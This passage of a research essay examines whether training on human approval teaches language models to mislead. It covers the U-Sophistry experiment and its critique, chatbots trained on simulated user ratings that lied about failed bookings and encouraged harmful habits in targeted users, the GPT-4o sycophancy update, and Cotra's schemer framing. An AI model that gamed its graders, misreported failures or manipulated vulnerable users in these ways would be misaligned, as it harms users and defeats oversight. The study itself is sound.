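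Results for pretrained models remain mixed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports high rates of switching to a wrong answer in all the pretrained models it tested, but the earlier test on OpenAI's pretrained models did not reproduce the sycophancy that Perez and colleagues had found. Measurement problems may explain part of the disagreement, since pretrained models continue text and don't reliably answer questions, and some of the responses collected for *Don't Blame The Preferences* were malformed.

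*EvalSafetyGap* cites a mathematical analysis by Shapira and Benade in which RLHF can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the bias in the preference comparisons. A dataset that slightly favours agreement will make a model more agreeable, and one that favours correcting the user will make it less so. The small effect in OLMo 3 may therefore reflect its preference data more than training on approval in general.

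Human approval can also influence a model during the other stages of training. Example answers are texts that somebody considered worth imitating, and developers often generate them with models that have already been through preference training. A new model could then learn a habit of agreeing before anyone compares two of its answers.

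## The direct test: did RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

Sharma and colleagues had told their model to deceive people, which left open whether RLHF produces misleading text when nobody asks for it. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. They trained models with RLHF, then paid people to judge the outputs under a time limit. After training, approval rose, correctness hardly changed, and people accepted many more of the wrong outputs.

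They call this effect *U-Sophistry* (U for "unintended"). They contrast it with *I-Sophistry*, misleading behaviour that researchers deliberately cause through prompts, training data or rewards they expect a model to exploit. Much of the paper's importance depends on its claim to have found the unintended kind, a claim other researchers disputed after reading the code.

### Two tasks with known answers

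The first task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Each question concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options, the right one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

The second task used APPS, a benchmark of programming problems. Each problem comes with unit tests, 34 on average, which run the program on an input and check the output. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

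Wen and colleagues used two models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first trained both to imitate example solutions, which produced the "before" models, and then applied reinforcement learning to produce the "after" models.

### Three stand-ins for human approval

Each training run used an automatic stand-in for human judgement.

The reading task used two reward models. The *task-specific* model was trained on about 8,500 human judgements of answers with arguments, which another team had collected for a study of debate. The *general* model was trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two models the same question and vote for the better reply.

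There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues wrote a rule instead. In their pilot study, people evaluating programs had mostly written a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 to the rest.

The researchers later checked this rule against the evaluators' verdicts. The correlation was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts. The rule therefore predicted human approval better than correctness did, as the experiment required. But it was still the researchers' imitation of human judgement, and the reward for programming used no human ratings.

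### Evaluators against the clock

Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers on the freelance site Upwork as reading evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The team had started with 45 and dropped those with very low accuracy, especially people who agreed with whatever the model argued. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience, after removing some who were careless or apparently used ChatGPT.

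Evaluators on the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which was several thousand words long. They had far too little time to read it all, so they had to search for the relevant part or rely on the model's argument. Evaluators on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases.

Evaluators rated their confidence that each output was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. They earned more money for correct verdicts. They did not know which model had produced an output, and none of them saw the same question twice.

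Unlike the choices between two clips in the grasping case, these verdicts show directly when an output fooled an evaluator.

### More approval, and more mistakes

Wen and colleagues evaluated both models on 250 questions for each setting. The *error rate* is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, which the team calculated on questions both models got wrong.

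| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three settings. In the task-specific reading setting, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

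Each false positive rate comes from about 100 questions rather than 250, because the team drew 200 questions on which the two models were both right or both wrong, and balanced the two groups. If each output received one verdict, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the increases of 18 to 24 points.

The table can also show where the extra approval went. Let $R$ be the share of all outputs that are right and approved, $W$ the share that are wrong and approved, and $c$ the share that are correct. Then

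$$\text{approval} = R + W, \qquad \text{error rate} = (c - R) + W.$$

If $c$ stays the same, the change in $W$ is half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate, and the change in $R$ is half their difference. For programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so nearly all the added approval went to wrong programs. In the general reading setting, $W$ rose by 8.4 points and $R$ by 1.0.

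The task-specific setting was different. There $W$ rose by 10.8 points and $R$ fell by 4.8, so evaluators accepted more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. "More convincing" describes only part of this, since the outputs had also become harder to judge in general. (The calculation is approximate, because a one-point change in correctness would shift each figure by half a point.)

Evaluators were often confident when they were wrong. On the reading task, training increased the number of wrong answers that people accepted with 100% confidence. On the programming task, it mostly increased the number accepted with 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers hesitate to call any program free of bugs. The payment scheme discouraged confidence ratings of 50%, so Wen and colleagues warn against reading these figures as true probabilities.

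They also point out that developers often check a new model by reading a few of its outputs, and that these outputs can mislead developers just as they can mislead other human evaluators.

### A worse program that looked better

One APPS problem gives a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1. For each of many stretches of the list, the program has to work out whether rearranging the whole list could make that stretch add up to zero.

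Before RLHF, the model wrote a short program with a separate function named `check`. The function was wrong, and its clear layout helped people find the mistake. After RLHF, the model wrote a program with no separate functions, several nested loops and many conditions. People struggled to follow it and wrote tests instead. The program passed all their tests, so they approved it.

Both programs were wrong. The first passed 58.3% of the benchmark's own tests, and the second, which people approved, passed 26.8%.

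Other incorrect programs from the trained model followed the same pattern, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow than those from the original model. When an evaluator wrote three to five tests, these programs often passed them all, while the original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict human-written tests, but there is a simpler explanation. Training rewarded programs that handled simple inputs, and people in a hurry try simple inputs. A program that handles those correctly will pass most such tests, even if the model represents nothing about the person writing them. If so, the result supports the weaker prediction but gives no particular support to the stronger one.

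### Did the evaluators simply try less hard?

Wen and colleagues checked whether people made more mistakes because they had grown careless or because the sample contained a few gullible evaluators.

Reading evaluators used their full three minutes with either model. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them, with more variety. So evaluators did not put less effort into checking the trained model's answers, although the reading result suggests that people wanted more time.

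Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific reading setting, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming. A paired test gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, which is unsurprising with ten evaluators.

Another possibility is that reinforcement learning makes outputs more misleading regardless of what it rewards. To test this, the team trained models for correctness, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Evaluators then judged 160 of the 250 questions.

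Correctness went up this time. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imitation rewards. Programming evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. This is good evidence that the choice of reward caused the effect in programming.

The reading comparison is harder to interpret. The reward there depended only on the chosen option, so training did not reward good arguments, and the model's arguments were generally unconvincing. Evaluators often answered that they were unsure. Fewer of them accepted wrong answers, but that may be because the arguments had become less persuasive.

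### A detector that worked on planted deception only

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to write flawed code when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Those probes had an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that, given one flawed and one sound program, the probe would rank them correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

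The probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF, even after the team switched to a more flexible probe design and tried many settings. They conclude that a detector's success against planted deception is a poor guide to whether it will catch unintended deception.

The result is also weak evidence about the stronger prediction. If the model had known that a program was wrong and hidden this from the evaluator, that knowledge should have been somewhere in the network, where a good probe might have found it. The probe's failure fits a model that didn't know its programs were wrong, but a single probing method can miss knowledge that is there.

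### The story that nobody showed the reward model

The strongest criticism came from researchers who had wanted to build on the experiment. In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll say they started with the original code, planning to study AI feedback in place of human feedback. They posted their findings in December 2025, which later appeared in the ICLR 2026 blog track.

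They first noticed that a trained reading model would give the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting checkpoint published with the original code already answered B in 88.5% of cases. A model that always gives the same letter will be right about half the time, so training could not have been teaching it to read the stories.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to two features of the code:

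1. **The policy saw only the beginning of each story.** The code cut the text off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer, and in 86 to 88% of cases it judged that it was not.
2. **Neither reward model saw any of the story.** Each received the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument. It could assess whether the argument sounded good, but had nothing to check it against.

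The first flaw almost guaranteed one of the paper's headline results, that accuracy did not improve. If the policy could answer 13% of questions from the text and had to guess on the rest, its best possible accuracy would be $0.13 + 0.87 \times 0.5$, or about 57%. It started at around 52%, so accuracy had little room to rise, whatever the reward.

This estimate is probably a little too low. GPT-4o was asked whether the shortened text settled the answer unambiguously, but a model can sometimes beat chance using partial evidence or clues in the answer options. The run trained on correctness improved, so if it used the same shortened stories, there was some room for improvement, though not much.

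Because of the second flaw, nothing in training systematically favoured true answers. When the policy can't find the correct answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the main thing training can still improve is how persuasive the policy's argument is.

Neither feature is apparent from the original paper. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it. A reader would naturally take the list as shorthand. The paper doesn't mention that the code shortened the stories.

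### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repeated one setting, the reading task with the general reward. Using the original code, they got much the same result as before. The reward rose during training, and accuracy fell slightly.

They then changed several things at once. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, which required a model that could take in more text, so they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before it answered. The original policy had to name its answer first, so its argument could only justify a choice it had already made. They also rewrote the instructions for the policy and the reward model.

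Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. They interpret this as a complete reversal of the original finding.

A further run complicates that interpretation. Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but brought back the shortened stories and again withheld the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as one would expect. But reward hacking, which they defined as rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return.

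They nevertheless write that the reward hacking in the original simulation was "entirely due" to the two flaws. Their own results don't support this, because restoring the flaws didn't bring the hacking back. The newer model, the new instructions, or both had already removed it. Elsewhere they conclude, more defensibly, that the original effect is fragile, because it disappeared after changes that should not matter much to a general property of RLHF.

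The new instructions may have mattered more than they seem to. They told the policy that a fact checker would mark each quotation as verified or unverified, and told the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. The original model had misled people partly by inventing quotations, so the rerun may have blocked that tactic as well as repairing the pipeline. If the marking stayed in place when the shortened stories were reintroduced, it could help explain why the hacking did not return.

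The rerun's definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original hypothesis. Wen and colleagues predicted that the reward would rise without a matching rise in correctness. A run in which the reward rises while accuracy stays at chance would fit that prediction but not the rerun's definition.

Chandna and colleagues could not separate these factors because they had little computing power. Each run used eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and the team could do only one run at a time.

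### Accuracy is not the same as being harder to fool

The rerun involved no human evaluators. It measured the reward and the accuracy, and neither shows how convincing the remaining wrong answers were.

Accuracy and the false positive rate could both have risen. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, while the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. People would have accepted a wrong answer in $0.51 \times 0.467$, or 24%, of all cases before training and $0.28 \times 0.702$, or 20%, afterwards. They would accept wrong answers slightly less often overall, but any wrong answer they saw would be much more likely to fool them.

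Chandna and colleagues argue that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so if it has stopped doing the first, it should not do the second. Wen and colleagues reason similarly. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because average reward can be good even when the model exploits the reward model on part of the data. On questions that a model still gets wrong after training, it can earn reward only by making a wrong answer look right. At 72% accuracy, those are more than a quarter of the questions.

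The rerun shows, as the original experiment could not, that training on a reward learned from human preferences produced a large gain in true quality when the policy could read the story and the reward model could check it. Some of that gain may have come from bringing out an ability the model already had. A Llama 3.1 model given the full story should do better than 49% on a choice between two options, and Chandna and colleagues attribute the low start to limited preparation before reinforcement learning.

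### The programming result is less affected

The critics also found problems in the programming experiment. Its code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which affected 30 to 35% of problems, and limited the model's programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, since longer programs would be cut short and fail. Dense code is harder for people to read, so the limit could explain the tangled programs without the model having learned to mislead evaluators.

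They did not rerun the programming experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of its effect. There are good reasons to agree. The policy received about two-thirds of the programming problems in full. The reward came from running the program, so the missing information that disabled the reading rewards didn't affect it. The length limit might explain why the programs were hard to read, but not why they passed people's tests so often and the benchmark's tests so seldom. Rewarding success on two simple tests explains that directly. Models trained for correctness presumably had the same length limit, yet they didn't show the same effect.

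A different weakness of the programming result is that its reward came from a fixed rule, which the researchers designed to miss the same errors as the evaluators. The result shows what happens when training rewards code for passing a few simple tests and hurried people then check it in the same way. Developers create much the same situation when they reward a model for passing an inadequate set of tests, but training a reward model on human comparisons is different.

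### The reply

The original team did not accept that these features were bugs. According to Chandna and colleagues, the team replied that flaws in the reward were an intrinsic part of the design, because real human evaluators have limited information. People with little time cannot check a long article for every answer, and judges in earlier research on debate had not seen the full story either. The team added that popular reinforcement learning software commonly shortens inputs, and that leading laboratories might be able to train on long texts but many other companies could not.

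They also defended the word "unintended". They had not prompted or trained the models to deceive anyone, and their rewards did not explicitly favour deception. They argued that there is a large gap between a flawed reward model and a deceived human, so they had not built in the deception of humans. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line in different places.

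The defence of the word "unintended" is fair. Nobody chose the rewards to produce fabricated quotations or tangled code, or could have been sure that tricks learned from a reward model would work on people.

The defence that the setup was realistic is less convincing. A hurried evaluator can still look up a quotation in the passage, as the evaluators in the experiment could, but the reward model had no passage to check. The judges in the earlier debate research also had help that the reward model lacked, including a tool that verified quotations. Even if the evaluator's information is limited, that doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the policy. A company that could train only on short texts would probably not choose questions about long ones.

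The reply also described the work as a *model organism*, a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. Such experiments are respectable and can show that a failure is possible, but the paper had made the more ambitious claim that the behaviour emerged from "standard, innocuous practices". One reader of the critique observed that later papers had cited the work as a natural example of misalignment, which is how the paper had presented it.

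Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. They object that the experiment provides little evidence about how often it happens when developers train on paid annotators' judgements.

### Do tricks that fool a model also fool people?

In all three of the original settings, the policy trained against an automatic stand-in for human evaluators, and its tricks then worked on people. A separate experiment with human subjects supports this step in the argument, which the rerun did not examine.

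In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models, called provers, to write solutions for a smaller model, the *verifier*, to check. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that fooled it. They then trained the verifier on the provers' solutions and repeated the process, so the verifier became harder to fool with each round.

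The researchers then had people check the solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. These people had played no part in the training, so the sneaky prover's ability to fool a small model had carried over to humans.

This makes the original finding more plausible, because it shows that such a transfer can happen in a different set-up, but it does not settle the dispute about ordinary RLHF. The sneaky prover was rewarded specifically for wrong answers that passed as correct, which is I-Sophistry in Wen and colleagues' terms. RLHF rewards a convincing answer whether it is right or wrong, and being right usually helps.

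As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues recommend training a capable model, like the helpful prover, to write solutions that a weaker model can check, since this also made the solutions easier for people to check. The reward in the earlier programming experiment did not depend on whether anyone could read the program, and the trained model's wrong programs were less readable than before training.

### What remains of the result

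The critics did not repeat the human study, but they gave no reason to doubt its measurements. In a blind comparison, people accepted wrong outputs from the trained models far more often than wrong outputs from the original ones, although they put in no less effort. These evaluator errors became more common after training on rewards that imitated human approval. The experiment therefore demonstrates the weaker prediction in language models, at least under conditions that favour it.

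It is unclear how far the finding extends to ordinary RLHF, particularly for the reading task. In that task, the policy usually lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model could never check the answer. A competent developer would avoid both conditions where possible, and current models can easily process a 5,000-token story.

These conditions also arise outside the experiment, though less severely, whenever a task is too hard for the model to solve and too laborious for the evaluator to check. The model can still learn to present its attempt well, and the evaluator may reward the presentation. On this reading, the experiment exaggerated a real problem, which better models and longer inputs shift to harder tasks but don't eliminate. The rerun suggests that training mostly improves the answer when the model can get it right and the evaluator can tell.

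A decisive experiment would give the policy and the reward model the full text of the story, train with and without the quotation checks, and measure the false positive rate with timed human evaluators. The original human study took about 150 hours of evaluator time, so repeating it on repaired models would take modest effort.

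## Training on users' ratings, 2024 to 2026

Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators extra for correct verdicts. People who click thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer have no such incentive to check it first, and the harm from bad advice may not appear until weeks later. Users also differ in how easily an answer can mislead them, as some want hard truths and others will reward any excuse to put off quitting smoking.

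Developers want these ratings anyway, because they are free, keep arriving after release and track whether customers are satisfied. But a model usually knows a good deal more about a user than about an annotator. It generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so a trick pays off only if it works on annotators on average. A user brings a conversation and sometimes a stored profile, which allows the model to treat different people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated what training does with that information. (Micah Carroll later advised the critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment, which calls user feedback "importantly different" from annotator feedback.)

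### Four simulated services

Williams and colleagues built four settings in which they expected trouble. They trained a separate copy of the 8-billion-parameter chatbot Llama 3 in each. The ratings ran from 1 to 10.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned | Average rating, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem, as in therapy | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit | 4.3 → 8.6 |
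| Booking a table, ticket or room | Not hearing about an error | To claim success or change the subject | 2.9 → 8.3 |
| Asking whether to do something risky | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the risks and encourage it | 8.4 → 9.5 |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with extreme views | 6.8 → 9.6 |

Language models simulated all the users, so the results show how training on exploitable ratings affects a model, but not how many real people would give such ratings.

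The training method, a repeated form of Kahneman–Tversky optimization, suits thumbs-up data because it needs only examples marked good or bad, not pairs of answers to the same question. In each round, the chatbot held new conversations, and the researchers marked the top-rated sixteenth as good and the bottom-rated sixteenth as bad. Training made replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. The next round used the updated chatbot.

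The original chatbot had been through safety training and behaved well, except in some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. One trained chatbot told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small dose of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. Another told a transplant patient that missing a day's medication wouldn't make a huge difference.

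The booking setting closely resembles Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden error message. The booking tool always failed, and only the chatbot could see the error message, which even included an instruction not to give false information. After training, the chatbot told a couple that their anniversary table was reserved. Users rated the lie highly because they didn't know the booking had failed.

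Some of this behaviour spread to settings the chatbot had never trained in. The copy trained only to advise on risky actions also lied about bookings, and its average rating there was 7.7. Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

Parts of the set-up are artificial, because real booking tools usually work and risky actions don't reliably turn out well. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points and claim only that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings.

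### One exploitable user in fifty

In those runs, every user gave exploitable ratings. That is a fair assumption when nobody can see the booking error, but not when people discuss personal problems, because many would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population, in which as few as 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user.

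The chatbot learned to encourage the exploitable users and gave the others appropriate advice. In one example, a restaurant owner asked for help with his temper. The chatbot suggested looking for the causes of his anger when his profile described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout at his staff more when the profile described him as believing that the chatbot's advice was infallible.

The ratings explain why such a small minority is enough. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

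| Chatbot | Rating from exploitable users | Rating from other users | Average if 2% are exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained only with exploitable users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% exploitable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

A chatbot that encouraged everybody's bad habits would lose far more approval than it gained. On these figures, it would get more approval than the original only if more than about 55% of users were exploitable. But a chatbot that can tell users apart can gain approval from the exploitable ones, however few there are, without losing any from the rest.

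The average rises by 0.39 points, and nearly nine-tenths of the increase comes from ordinary users, so a developer watching the average would have little reason to worry.

Profiles that called some users gullible made the task look easy, so the researchers tried other cues. They also made half of the users exploitable. In one version, the only difference was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original chatbot more careful. When only subtle hints or the user's next reply distinguished the groups, the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

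A change in behaviour when the evaluator changes does not necessarily support the stronger prediction, that models will knowingly play to whoever grades them. In the experiment with colours, liking red revealed nothing about a person's judgement, so the chatbot could succeed by learning a correlation between a word and a rating, without understanding why it held.

Williams and colleagues also let trained models reason in a private scratchpad before answering. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, it consisted of arguments that the harmful reply was the right one, which the researchers call "motivated reasoning". Written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so this is only weak evidence against deliberate manipulation.

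### Safeguards that shifted the problem

One attempted remedy, mixing ordinary safety training into every round, had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data.

The researchers also had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter. It often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

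In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. When a user who wanted a film festival pass mentioned that subtitles might be tiring, the chatbot agreed and suggested watching a trailer first. This is harder to catch than the lie, because a person who decides to skip a festival may never learn that the booking had failed, while a couple with no reservation will find out at the restaurant. The filter missed many such cases, although it had been told that users could not see errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

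Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. The chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. Adding safety data made the results even more misleading. A chatbot trained in the therapy setting with safety data still encouraged users' harmful habits, yet it scored 0.06 on one of the sycophancy tests, better than the original's 0.14 (lower is better).

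Williams and colleagues did not train on real users, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. They point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. This suggests a link, but it doesn't show that the training produced those replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

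A better-documented case followed within months. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which was then the model behind ChatGPT and its 500 million weekly users. The release finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

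OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, described the training in more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

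Nothing in the review process stopped the release:

- OpenAI's standard test sets gave generally good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

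OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check on this change because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings should do well in a trial that counts the same kind of rating. In the summarisation experiments of 2020, the problem came to light because labellers disliked what the reward model scored highly, whereas here the people who supplied part of the reward also helped judge the result.

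OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users look good. This commitment most directly addresses what went wrong, because it lets a tester's judgement override the ratings. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its approval process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It planned to change how it uses feedback so as to favour long-term satisfaction, and to let users choose between several default personalities.

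### What the two explanations leave open

OpenAI's explanations show that users' ratings were part of the reward and that the company thinks they contributed to the sycophancy, but not how much. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It published no weights for the reward signals and no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update. It also published no results from training the same update without the ratings, which would have come closest to showing how much they contributed.

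The two explanations also leave it unclear what was new. The first says OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. The second describes an additional reward signal based on those ratings but doesn't explain how the earlier use differed.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* found that preference training did not account for most of the sycophancy it measured in open models, which gives some reason to suspect other stages of training. But the study did not include ChatGPT, and it examined the sources of a model's overall sycophancy. OpenAI had to explain a sudden increase from one version to the next, and something that changed between them must have caused it. Users' ratings are an obvious candidate, though the fresher data could also have contributed.

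### Flattery that people noticed

In line with the early warnings, the new version did well with the users who tried it, but OpenAI later judged it worse. The warnings mostly concerned deceptions the evaluator cannot detect, such as a fake picture of a diamond, but this one lasted a weekend. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about it.

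Users rate one answer at a time, and one warm answer can seem reasonable. Flattery becomes obvious when the same person gets it all day, or when people compare answers and find that the model has praised everyone's ideas. Together, millions of users could notice flattery that their individual ratings had failed to penalise. Comparing clips of a robot hand that hovers in front of a ball would not reveal that it isn't holding the ball, because every clip looks like a successful grasp.

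Users who notice a chatbot's flattery may still miss the errors it covers, such as flaws in their business plan that the chatbot failed to mention. Some may also notice the flattery and keep using the chatbot anyway. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, quotes one user who wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." Others used the chatbot only for practical tasks in response.

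People noticed the GPT-4o update's flattery because it was conspicuous. A version that flattered only a few receptive users, like the chatbot in the 2% experiment, would have drawn much less attention.

### Do users really reward agreement?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users rate agreeable answers more highly. Experiments with real people mostly support this, though the effect depends on what the agreeable answers are compared with.

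Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

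In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing back on factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. About 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy or improve an email. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the one with no special instructions.

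Training on these ratings would push a model away from the accurate version, but would not clearly make it more flattering than the ordinary model. The accurate version may have scored low partly because of its manner. It was instructed to point out problems in people's reasoning, and the policy questions had no right answer that could have shown it was correct.

Experiments like these don't compare users with paid annotators. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison by examining existing datasets of human choices. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The researchers then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one.

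Overall, this preference for agreement was small, and slightly lower among visitors to Chatbot Arena (8.6 points) than among crowdworkers who judged answers for Anthropic (10.6 points). But when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or a personal conflict, it was 23.4 points among Arena visitors and 3.4 among crowdworkers. When more was at stake, the preference grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Arena visitors and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 among crowdworkers. In a third dataset, built to study differences in values among annotators in five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to invalid moral claims.

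This is the best evidence so far that users are weaker evaluators than annotators on the questions where good evaluation matters most. However, the comparison wasn't controlled, because the groups judged different conversations and different models' answers. Arena visitors had also come to compare models, so they may judge differently from people who want help with their own problems.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested how information about the user affects a model after training. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of an invented user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The questions were designed to invite agreement, so the everyday effect may be smaller. But the increase required no further training,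 and the profiles contained the same kind of information that Williams and colleagues' chatbot had used to identify exploitable users.

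## The stronger prediction: models that knowingly play to the grader

Trial and error could account for the hovering hand, the tangled programs and the chatbot that encouraged bad habits, even if none of these systems had any notion of a grader. But Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that more capable models would understand their training well enough to see when honesty would reduce their reward, and would be dishonest in those cases.

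A model that earns a high score for bad work is *knowingly* playing to the grader only if it represents both what people wanted and how they will judge the result, and acts on the expected judgement when the two conflict.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

Cotra introduced the idea in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) with a hiring story. An eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and needs an adult to run it. The child has no trusted adult to ask and sees no CVs or references, so they have to choose using tests they come up with themselves. Some applicants are *saints*, who want to help. Others are *sycophants*, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are *schemers*, who have their own plans for the money.

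The child could ask applicants to explain their strategies, but would choose the explanation that sounds best to an eight-year-old. If the child instead hired whoever made the decisions an eight-year-old would make, those decisions would ruin the company. The child could also let each applicant run the company for a while and keep the one whose trial went best, but a sycophant would make the trial look good, and a schemer would behave until it was over.

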